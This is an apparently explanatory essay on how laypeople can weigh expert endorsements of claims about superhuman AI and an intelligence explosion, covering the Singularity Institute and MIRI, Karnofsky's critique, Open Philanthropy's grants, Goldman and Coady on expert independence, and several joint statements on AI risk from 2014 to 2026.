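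Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, thought people should judge a research programme as a whole over time, not theory by theory. A programme has a "hard core" of claims its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions they adjust when something goes wrong. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and assumed an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, which nobody ever found. Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

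Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. A programme is degenerating if its members only explain away failures. He allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted how badly it was doing, though he thought foundations could then refuse to fund them. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos had set no time limit, so a programme's defenders could always ask for a few more years.

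In Lakatos's terms, the Singularity Institute's hard core was the claim that superhuman AI would by default pursue goals that are disastrous for people. Its protective belt was its theories about how to design safe goals. A funder could ask whether work on the belt was producing anything without first deciding whether the core was true. But most of this work was mathematics about machines that didn't exist, so it made few testable predictions. Lakatos's standard suits experiments on existing AI systems much better.

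The philosopher Will Fleisher asks what attitude a researcher should have towards a theory that many equally able colleagues reject. A modest researcher would seriously doubt it, but somebody has to defend an unpopular theory long enough to find out whether it works. In *Rational Endorsement* (2018), Fleisher argues that researchers can commit to a theory, and defend it stubbornly in their research, without believing it. He calls this attitude "endorsement", but "research commitment" is a clearer name here because the attitude differs from the public statements in the table.

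Most astronomers explain the movement of galaxies by invisible dark matter, while a minority try to explain it by modifying the law of gravity. A member of the minority might privately give the idea a 10 per cent chance of being right and still spend a career on it, because astronomy is better off if somebody does. Colleagues at a conference understand that the astronomer may be arguing for a position without believing it, but a newspaper reader who sees the headline "Astronomer says Einstein was wrong" does not know this.

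On Fleisher's account, a research commitment is rational because it helps a group of researchers find the truth, so that justification doesn't carry over to decisions outside research. An AI safety researcher may reasonably work on the assumption that an intelligence explosion is coming, but a minister needs to know how probable the researcher really thinks it is. An outsider can't tell this from the researcher's choice of career, though people who spend decades on an idea often come to believe it.

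### The Singularity Institute's missing supporters

In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German reader of LessWrong, asked whether he should believe the Singularity Institute's claims. The arguments seemed consistent to him, but he couldn't tell whether they had any firm basis. He also asked why well-informed outsiders such as Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil weren't using their influence to warn people, and why the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, hadn't signalled their support.

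One reply cited David Chalmers, who thought an intelligence explosion was quite likely to follow human-level AI and considered the possible disasters important. Yet he probably wouldn't have written about this for some time if the Institute hadn't invited him to speak at its Singularity Summit. Chalmers said the subject carried a stigma because of science fiction and the early failures of AI. Some AI researchers also feared that talk of danger would turn the public against their field, as had happened with genetically engineered crops.

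The reply gives a good reason not to treat silence as disagreement. But Chalmers had spoken about whether the event was possible, likely and important, and Kruel also had doubts about the Institute, which was asking for money. Kruel said the reply hadn't answered his main question, which was how people arrived at their estimates. In the same discussion he mentioned that he was a donor himself, so he was already backing the programme while he wondered whether to believe the claim.

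Kruel also wrote to experts. One replied with a tirade that called the Institute a cult and claimed that Eliezer Yudkowsky had never written a computer program. Readers soon found a program Yudkowsky had written. Kruel learned from the email that an expert despised the Institute, but he learned little about whether superhuman AI was dangerous.

People could also take the danger seriously and still want the Institute to have less money. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post by someone who cared about preventing human extinction, argued that Yudkowsky's grand claims about his own importance put sensible people off the subject, and that donating to the Institute therefore did harm. Anyone counting endorsements would have to record this person as supporting the cause but opposing the organisation.

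Karnofsky (2011) asked the Institute the question about supporters in an interview with Jasen Murray and other staff. Karnofsky agreed with many of the Institute's most controversial views, including that badly designed AI could wipe out humanity. But he knew little about AI research, so he looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the Institute's arguments, and the people he knew personally who seemed best placed to judge shared his objections. Many impressive people had spoken at the Summit, but few of them explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

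The staff named two supporters. Peter Thiel, the investor, had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the Institute had raised over the previous year. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas and had found no one. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. Tallinn's search is some evidence that the question deserves study, though he looked only briefly and in one region. It has no bearing on whether this team could solve the problem.

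Karnofsky told the Institute that he wanted to see patents, publications or products. The Institute didn't need any of these for its mission, but he thought people with rare insight ought to be able to do something that many others had tried and failed to do. He suggested harmless products such as translation software. The staff replied that publishing methods useful for building AI could be dangerous. If they were right, withholding the methods was responsible, but it also deprived outsiders of the evidence they would need to trust the staff.

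### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend the Institute. He had previously avoided arguing about AI itself because he thought others were better qualified. After many conversations with the Institute's supporters and critics, he no longer believed his objections were a layman's misunderstandings.

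The first half of Karnofsky's critique is about the Institute's research, which aimed to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are in reasonable harmony with what people want. He thought a powerful machine built on such a theory would still have a more than 90 per cent chance of causing disaster, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred "tool" AI such as Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He also thought the future would probably turn out so differently from what the Institute imagined that its theory would be irrelevant.

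The second half is about the organisation, and in it Karnofsky complained of a "lack of impressive endorsements". He thought that claims with such enormous implications should have won over more eminent people if the Institute had argued them well. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either agreed with the Institute's specific views, and their talks at the Summit made him think they disagreed. Thiel wanted innovation in general to go faster, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AI to be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the Institute because they liked the Summit or ambitious technology.

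He said his opinion would move somewhat if the two men clearly endorsed the Institute's arguments and the importance of Friendliness theory. This is sensible, because the weight of an endorsement depends on what the person agreed with. His wider inference is weaker, because a good argument won't win endorsements from people who never read it, and he had himself noticed that famous people mostly ignored the Institute.

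Anyone could check Karnofsky's other complaints without knowing about AI. The Institute had set few measurable goals. Its core staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on research. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He also saw no good evidence that its staff were unusually rational, although they taught rationality.

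### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser (2012) answered as the Institute's director in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He conceded that the Institute's arguments were often vague, that its leaders had often managed it badly, and that he and others had overestimated their own rationality. Two former employees had taken money, and courts had ordered them to repay it. He also agreed that the Institute generally lacked impressive endorsements, and said it hadn't tried very hard to get them.

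He found the coverage in the leading AI textbook more impressive than a celebrity's name. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gave three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work, but didn't mention the much larger academic field of machine ethics. Its authors know AI thoroughly, so their attention is good evidence that the question deserves study. But textbooks also describe ideas that their authors doubt, so covering the topic isn't a recommendation to donate.

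Muehlhauser also argued that the case for the Institute required fewer assumptions than Karnofsky thought. It didn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but on the claims that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. Copying alone could bring rapid change, because if computers were already plentiful when someone wrote the first human-level program, there might soon be billions of copies of it. The Institute also wasn't committed to one design for safe AI. It wanted to employ experts to work out the best approach, which could be tool AI if that turned out to be safe.

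Karnofsky responded that the Institute's mission could now be read in three ways: it might be putting together a team to build a Friendly AI, developing a theory of safe goals that another team could use, or committed to reducing the risks of AI by whatever means worked.

He argued that the broader an organisation's mission was, the more impressive the organisation had to be. If a group works only on a theory of safe goals, a donor can find out who else is working on it, compare their qualifications, and check whether the promised papers appear. A group that promises to do whatever helps is much harder to compare with others or hold accountable for a specific result, so the donor has to rely on the general ability of its staff and needs better evidence of that ability.

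Muehlhauser's defence described the mission more broadly, which weakened the objections to Friendliness theory because the Institute could always change its approach. But it also required donors to place more trust in the people choosing that approach. As evidence of their ability, Muehlhauser had offered Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, Yudkowsky's popular Harry Potter fan fiction, and the Summit, which had brought in Chalmers. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but didn't think they were enough evidence.

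They also disagreed about whom to compare the Institute with. Muehlhauser thought it was enough that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that the Institute compared well with other groups working on it, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for money. Wei Dai, a regular participant on LessWrong, asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard for the broadest mission, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years. The challenge was fair, because a new field may have no impressive organisations, and a donor who waits for one may delay its appearance. Karnofsky's alternative was to put money in a fund for later use on the same cause.

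### Experts on different rungs

Kruel kept writing to experts, and between 2011 and 2013 he published the interviews under his LessWrong name, XiXiDu. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects them. He approached almost anyone with a reputation, mostly AI researchers, but also the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Because he asked about several positions separately, the answers show how little an expert's view on one predicts their view on the next.

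| Expert | Even chance of human-level AI | Chance it becomes vastly superhuman within five years | Chance that badly made AI causes extinction | Is it important to make AI provably safe first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | By 2050 | 90% | 0.01% this century | Start now, with a little more money |
| Brandon Rohrer | By 2052 | Under 1% | Under 1% | No more money than now |
| Michael Littman | By 2062 | 1% | Close to zero | No, because it is impossible |
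| Tim Finin | In 100 years | 1% | 0.1% | No |
| Pat Hayes | Rejected the question | Zero | Zero | No |

Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, and Rohrer, a roboticist, gave almost the same date for human-level AI but very different odds of an intelligence explosion. Nilsson thought an explosion very likely and considered the goals of LessWrong "extremely important", but he put the chance of extinction this century at one in ten thousand. Advocates of the Singularity and sceptics about its danger could both quote him truthfully in support of their views.

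Littman, who studies how machines learn from rewards, thought human-level AI would probably come, but in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* he rejected the research the Institute wanted. He said that even people, after thousands of years of practice, aren't provably friendly to one another. He also doubted that a machine could become far more intelligent by examining itself, because learning requires experiments in the real world. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) records much the same opinion about five years later. He still expected machines to match human intelligence eventually, but thought this was very far off and saw no value in work on long-term AI risk.

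One of Littman's figures was partly a joke. He had given a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and 50 per cent by 2062, and a reader asked about the sudden jump. He explained that he had once plotted improvements in the methods for solving a famously hard class of logic problems, and that the line, if extended, reached a seemingly impossible level of efficiency in 2050. He didn't put much faith in the graph, but it had amused him. Anyone who adds such a figure to a table of expert forecasts treats it more seriously than the expert intended.

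Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was much more worried. TIME reports that in his 2011 interview he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. He also named AI as his greatest fear for the century. Yet he doubted that abstract safety work would get far while nobody knew how such a machine would operate. His view of that work was closer to Littman's than to the Institute's.

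Other experts refused to answer. One said that he was a roboticist and not a futurist, and another that he didn't know enough to give a firm opinion in public, though he might say more in a bar. Such refusals were common, so the published answers come from people unusually willing to speculate. Kruel's standard questions also didn't cover whether the Singularity Institute was capable of doing the work, so the interviews can't provide the endorsements that Karnofsky had found missing.

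### The grants to MIRI

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had made the risks of advanced AI a priority. It then had to decide whether concern about those risks was a reason to fund MIRI, the organisation best known for raising them.

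Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to examine MIRI's work, and published anonymous reviews of three recent papers. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and compared the research reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also suspected that the whole line of research would do less to reduce the danger than other work it could fund, though it was less sure of this. Some advisers thought the approach could be valuable if pursued well.

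Despite these strong reservations, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It knew its assessment could be wrong, and few other groups were working on the problem. It also credited MIRI with drawing attention and talented people to AI safety. A newspaper could have reported the grant as an endorsement of MIRI's research, although Open Philanthropy published its doubts when it announced the grant.

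In 2017 the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Most of its advisers were still sceptical, but an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's new paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, a computer might bet on whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 before it has had time to calculate the digit. MIRI's method keeps improving its probabilities, so that no quickly computed betting strategy can win unlimited money from it without risking unlimited losses.

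One enthusiast among many sceptics can matter a great deal to a funder who makes many risky grants and hopes that a few succeed. The enthusiast's view hardly changes the average opinion, but it raises the chance that the research will be extremely valuable. The funder still has to be careful, since anyone who consults enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. This reviewer was already interested in AI safety, which may have made the review more favourable.

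Open Philanthropy also considered how others would interpret its grants. In 2016, people might have taken a large grant to MIRI as a sign that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's approach was the best. By late 2017 it was also funding other AI safety researchers, so people were less likely to think so.

Karnofsky had meanwhile come to take the risks of AI much more seriously, as he explained in a 2016 essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had once given a lot of weight to how unworried informed people seemed. After talking at length with AI researchers, he decided that most of them hadn't examined the arguments closely, and he hadn't heard a convincing reason to dismiss the risk. Despite this change, his funder still had doubts about MIRI's research. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, which builds advanced AI, so his later statements about AI companies come from an employee of one.

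MIRI's leaders eventually lost confidence in the research, even as they became more certain than ever of the founding claim. In 2020 MIRI announced that the main new research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, because it no longer expected research on AI safety to succeed in time without a halt to AI development. This outcome fits the reviewers' doubts, but it doesn't show that the 2017 grant was a mistake, since a funder who backs long shots expects most of them to fail.

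### Who can judge a programme

Open Philanthropy's reviewers didn't need to know whether superhuman AI was coming. Similarly, radio astronomers can assess a search for signals from other civilisations even though nobody knows whether there are any to find. They can tell how faint a signal the telescope could detect, how many stars it has covered, and whether the team would recognise interference from a mobile phone. When the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed such a search in 1959, they admitted that they could hardly estimate its chance of success, but argued that without a search the chance was zero.

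Experts in several fields can assess parts of the research on the Singularity without being experts on the Singularity itself. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists can say whether a theorem is correct, new and difficult, even if they have never thought about AI. Statisticians can judge whether an experiment on an AI system supports its conclusion. Machine learning researchers can say whether a method would work on the systems that companies build today. An accountant, or any donor who reads the accounts, can find out where the money went.

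The relevance of research is harder to judge than its quality. Logical induction may be excellent mathematics and still make no AI system safer, if the systems that matter never reason in a way the theory describes. Judging its relevance requires knowing what superhuman AI will be like, so a reviewer would have to judge part of the founding claim again. But a reviewer can sometimes find a fault without that knowledge. *SIAI CV critique* examines an early proposal by Yudkowsky to have a powerful AI predict what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on that prediction. It objects that the prediction would yield many possible futures, and that people's wishes might not agree across all of them. A philosopher or a decision theorist can assess that objection whether or not anyone ever builds such an AI.

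People inside a programme know its weaknesses best, but they have already decided it is worth pursuing. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked AI safety experts (nobody from MIRI was available) what mistakes their own movement had made. Some said it had supported the leading AI companies and so encouraged a race between them. Others said it had too little independent thought or had neglected government policy. These critics had committed their careers to the field despite thinking it had made serious mistakes, so a donor can't infer from their commitment that they would fund any particular organisation within it.

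## What famous names and joint statements add

Economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates often sign short joint statements about AI. Newspapers tend to report how many people signed and how many of them have won a Nobel Prize. A layperson who understands what the signatories are endorsing still has to decide how much credibility each additional signature adds.

### Followers and independent judges

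Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing that a thousand followers share it, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

He proves the point with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. When two experts, X and Y, both endorse a claim, the rule is:

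new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier X is to endorse the claim if it is true than if it is false) × (the same figure for Y, given that X has endorsed it)

Suppose a layperson gives a Singularity-type claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Two experts then endorse it independently, and each is three times as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 1 × 3 × 3 to 9, or 9 to 9, which is a probability of 50 per cent. If the second expert copied the first, the second endorsement doesn't change the odds, so they stay at 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent.

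Y doesn't have to copy X every time for this to happen. If Y goes along with X 80 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right. Y might have separate evidence, or might have examined X's reasons and looked for objections X missed. In the second case the multiplier might be 1.5, which would bring the layperson to 33 per cent.

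A larger group can deserve less trust than a smaller one. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he still wouldn't advise a novice to side with them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we should treat experts as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same person.

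### Coady's objection

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Coady offers a qualified defence of "going by the numbers".

Followers can provide evidence through their choice of whom to follow, even if they copy that person's opinions. Suppose a layperson gives a claim about AI a 10 per cent chance of being true, and can't tell whether an AI researcher who endorses it has good judgement. A good judge would endorse 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, while a useless judge would endorse 40 per cent of both. If the researcher is equally likely to be either, the endorsement raises the layperson's estimate to only about 16 per cent. Now suppose that fifty physicists carefully investigate several AI researchers' past work, and forty of them decide to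 trust this one. If that convinces the layperson that the researcher is a good judge, the same endorsement raises the estimate from 10 to 25 per cent.

Goldman's proof still holds for anyone who already knows how reliable the first expert is, and it holds in practice when followers choose badly. If the physicists picked the researcher they had most often seen on television, their choice would give the layperson evidence only of the researcher's fame.

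Coady finds some truth behind Goldman's principle in what economists call information cascades. For example, a hundred people might decide in turn whether to sign a statement. Each starts at even odds that it is true, can see who has already signed, and has private information that is right two times out of three. If the first two people's information favours the statement, they sign, and the odds rise to 4 to 1 in favour. If the third person's information goes against it, the odds fall only to 2 to 1 in favour, so that person signs anyway, as does everyone after that for the same reason. A reader who sees all hundred signatures should still put the probability at 80 per cent, because only the first two depended on the signers' private information. If the statement is false, there is a one in nine chance that the first two people will both be misled and the other 98 will follow them.

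Organisers of open letters create similar conditions when they publish the eminent names first and then invite others to join. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that one statement, released with just over 200 names, had nearly 2,000 within days. People who signed later could see that 16 Nobel laureates already had. Many of these later signatories probably had good reasons of their own, but a reader can't tell how many.

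### Independence is not isolation

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén claimed to have proved that agreement among experts is more reliable when they decide more independently. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, finds a flaw in the proof.

Experts who influence one another agree more often, but the extra agreement could be on true claims or false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent experts agree unanimously on 30 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones. Their agreement then triples the odds that a claim is true. Experts who influence one another might agree on 30 per cent of both, in which case their agreement is no evidence either way. Or they might agree on 50 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, which would make their agreement stronger evidence than the independent group's. Dellsén assumed that both groups agree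 equally often on true claims, so all the extra agreement had to be on false ones.

Wright still thinks independence is valuable, because people who think for themselves can raise more objections to a mistaken claim. But to do this, they also have to know different things. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. We may therefore learn less about the whole of a Singularity-type claim from a list of 200 economists than from a dozen people from different fields who have tried to find fault with one another's reasoning.

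Wright also warns that asking experts for a joint text can put pressure on some of them to give way. Norwegian and Swedish governments appoint expert committees whose reports often present a consensus, since agreement impresses people. Anyone drafting an open letter can avoid this pressure by choosing words that almost everyone would sign, but then the signatures mean less.

### The people who did not sign

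A list of signatories doesn't show how many people declined. Suppose again that an expert has a 60 per cent chance of signing if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The chance of refusing is then 40 per cent if the claim is true and 80 per cent if it is false, so each signature triples the odds that the claim is true and each refusal halves them. If organisers approach five experts and two agree, the signatures raise the layperson's odds from 1:9 to 1:1, and the three refusals lower them to 1:8. That is a probability of 11 per cent, close to the initial 10 per cent, whereas someone who read only the two names in a newspaper would be left at 50 per cent.

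Researchers who survey experts usually publish how many didn't reply, but organisers of open letters rarely publish how many people declined to sign. Even if they did, refusals would be hard to interpret, since people decline because they dislike one word, their employer forbids it, or they never sign anything.

### What signatories gain and lose

Goldman lists evidence of interests and biases among the things a novice can use to judge experts. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which only 5 per cent of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations. A whole discipline can also share a bias, for instance when its members exaggerate their findings to attract funding, and a shared bias is much harder for outsiders to detect.

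What people stand to gain or lose by speaking matters because it changes how likely they are to speak when the claim is false. An executive who benefits from a warning might be 90 per cent likely to sign it if it is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false, so the signature multiplies the odds that the warning is true by only about 1.1. A researcher who would lose a lot by signing might be 30 per cent likely to sign if the warning is true and 5 per cent likely if it is false, so that signature multiplies the odds by six.

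It is often hard to tell whether an AI company benefits from talk of superintelligence. Such talk can attract investors, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors, but frightening the public may also bring regulation on the company itself. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, the Future of Life Institute tells readers to take predictions from inside the companies "with a grain of salt" because of the incentive to create hype. The Institute is a campaign group that depends on people taking the danger seriously, so its own material warrants the same caution.

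Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known example of someone who gave something up to speak out. He left his job at Google in 2023, saying that he wanted to be able to speak freely about the dangers of AI, though at 75 and with a secure reputation he risked less than a young researcher would have. The risk was also greater when David Chalmers began writing about an intelligence explosion. The subject carried a stigma then, so signing a statement was embarrassing for a respected academic, which made the signature informative. Someone who joins 2,000 colleagues in signing one in 2026 takes very little risk.

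### What the statements commit people to

The best-known joint texts differ a great deal in what their signatories agreed to.

| Text | Key wording | Who signed or wrote it | What they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article, May 2014 | Dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction is potentially "our worst mistake in history" | Three physicists and an AI researcher | The event is possible and deserves research |
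| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | AI researchers, executives and thousands of others | A policy |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | AI researchers, heads of AI companies, other academics and public figures | The danger is serious enough to work on |
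| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold | AI researchers, politicians, religious leaders, entertainers | A policy |
| Economists' statement, July 2026 | AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" | Economists, AI researchers, executives | Upheaval is possible soon, so people should study it and prepare |
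| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | No automated system may take the final decision to use a nuclear weapon | Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders, former heads of state | A policy on weapons |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | Automating AI research "could lead to" an intelligence explosion | Mostly AI researchers, with an economist and a philosopher among others | The event is possible, there is some evidence for it, and governments should prepare |

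None of these texts commits anyone to the view that a Singularity is likely.

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote the 2014 article with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The *Independent* published it under a headline that named only Hawking. The four repeated I. J. Good's argument and pointed out that no physical law prevents people from arranging particles to compute better than a brain does, which physicists are qualified to judge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later complained that Hawking and others who called AI an existential threat didn't work in AI. His complaint doesn't apply to Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and it doesn't rebut the point about physical law. But it is a reason not to take Hawking's word on how soon such machines might come or how hard they would be to control. The article also named several institutes working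 on the problem, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found, but naming them didn't amount to an assessment of their research.

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence that ends by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at one in three. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, said that people found it difficult to voice these concerns and that it wanted to show how many experts shared them. It succeeded, because a researcher who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule could now see that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed.

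The superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Its signatories range from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Prince Harry has no special knowledge of AI, but the second condition concerns what the public wants, and he has as much right to be heard on that as a computer scientist. The first condition is harder to apply, because the signatories didn't specify which scientists would have to agree.

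Press offices often introduce the people behind a joint statement by their prizes. 25 researchers published a paper on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science* in May 2024. The University of Oxford's press release about it, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), introduces Hinton as the world's most-cited computer scientist and Andrew Yao as China's first winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Citations and prizes are good evidence of past research, but not of skill at foreseeing disasters. Another co-author, Daniel Kahneman, had argued that experts' intuitions are unreliable on this kind of long-range question.

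### Two lists of laureates in one week

On 13 July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released the statement "We Must Act Now". It is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*. The signatories write that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and could bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. The statement ends with a call to "understand the economics of transformative AI" and build suitable institutions (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

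Every sentence about the future in the statement contains "may" or "could", so a sceptic could sign it without changing any forecast. The Next Web, under the heading "The sceptics blinked", found the signatures more interesting than the warning. BeSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces a report that the *Wall Street Journal* had surveyed 16 leading economists a month earlier. Half expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. All 16 could have accepted that AI *could* displace many workers. Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates who signed, had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years.

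Signatories' comments on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) also show that they signed for different reasons. Korinek warned that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt. Acemoglu wanted to redirect AI so that it helps workers. Cunningham said that "we are driving in the fog". Counting the names therefore groups together people who expect upheaval, people who dislike the present direction of AI and people who don't know what will happen.

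Axios points out that the signatories include Paul Krugman from the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right, so shared political bias is unlikely to explain their agreement. Financial interest is harder to rule out, because the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. The statement also calls for more research on the subject its organisers study. Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) counted 15 laureates and the organisers counted 16, but neither count measures how many of them had studied AI.

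Three days later, another group of laureates adopted the Rome Declaration after a meeting at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. ZENIT's *Here Is What the Vatican Summit of Nobel Laureates* (2026) had put expected attendance at 30 laureates and 20 leading figures in AI. The organisers included the Pugwash movement, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and an international association of physicians against nuclear war. The declaration is mainly about weapons. According to Valledaostaglocal.it's *Roma firma la pace del futuro* (2026), the signatories want a treaty to keep people in control of nuclear launches, and they also mention job losses and the power of large technology companies. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) quotes their fear that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement "in a crisis".

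People who have spent decades on nuclear disarmament are well placed to make that argument, and it applies to AI systems far less capable than a person. A count of the laureates who "warned about AI" that week might have come to more than forty, but it would have combined economists worried about jobs with campaigners worried about missiles, and it would have been no evidence for an intelligence explosion.

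### The intelligence explosion paper

The paper of 28 September 2026 is much closer to Good's claim. More than 20 people wrote it, among them Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. They summarise the argument in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side. Automating the research could therefore add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These would help build better systems, and years of progress might take months or less.

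They describe the evidence for this as preliminary. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain and list things that could prevent it, including shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. But earlier in the article, Olson writes that, according to the paper, AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Changing "could" to "will" turns a warning about a possibility into a prediction and attributes that prediction to 20 eminent people.

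Co-authors have usually done more than signatories, because they at least had the chance to object to a long argument before publication. The mix of fields is also closer to what Wright recommends than a list of economists would be. An economist can question an assumption about growth that an AI researcher might not notice. However, the authors produced one paper together, so it doesn't count as 20 separate investigations. Those who worked on one part may have trusted their colleagues on the others, and outsiders can't see who checked what.

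*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) says that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to agree with the paper, but Pachocki and Clark still have a stake in their companies' success. Some of the main evidence also comes from those companies. Anthropic reported that the share of its research that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. However, the authors ask governments to place auditors inside AI companies and to consider a speed limit on progress, which could cost their employers a great deal. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is another interesting name because he belonged to the panel that once reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

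The same people also appear repeatedly. Hinton signed the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement, and co-wrote the *Science* paper and the September paper. A layperson who started at 10 per cent and tripled the odds for each of these four documents would reach 90 per cent from one man's opinion, while counting him once would give 25 per cent.

### Why people signed the pause letter

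In 2023 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Relatively few of those interviewed were mainly worried that AI might destroy humanity, although newspapers had treated the letter as a warning about that. Many were more concerned that competition was making companies release products too quickly, and many didn't expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much if it did. They had signed to slow the companies down or start a public discussion.

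The study covers only early signatories who agreed to talk, so it can't show what the thousands of others thought. But it is direct evidence that some people sign a statement whose main demand they don't expect anyone to meet. A signature on a policy statement is therefore weak evidence of what the signer expects to happen, even when the statement is strongly worded.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

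Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and journalists often call them the "godfathers of AI". Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could escape human control and wipe people out, but LeCun thinks this fear is unfounded.

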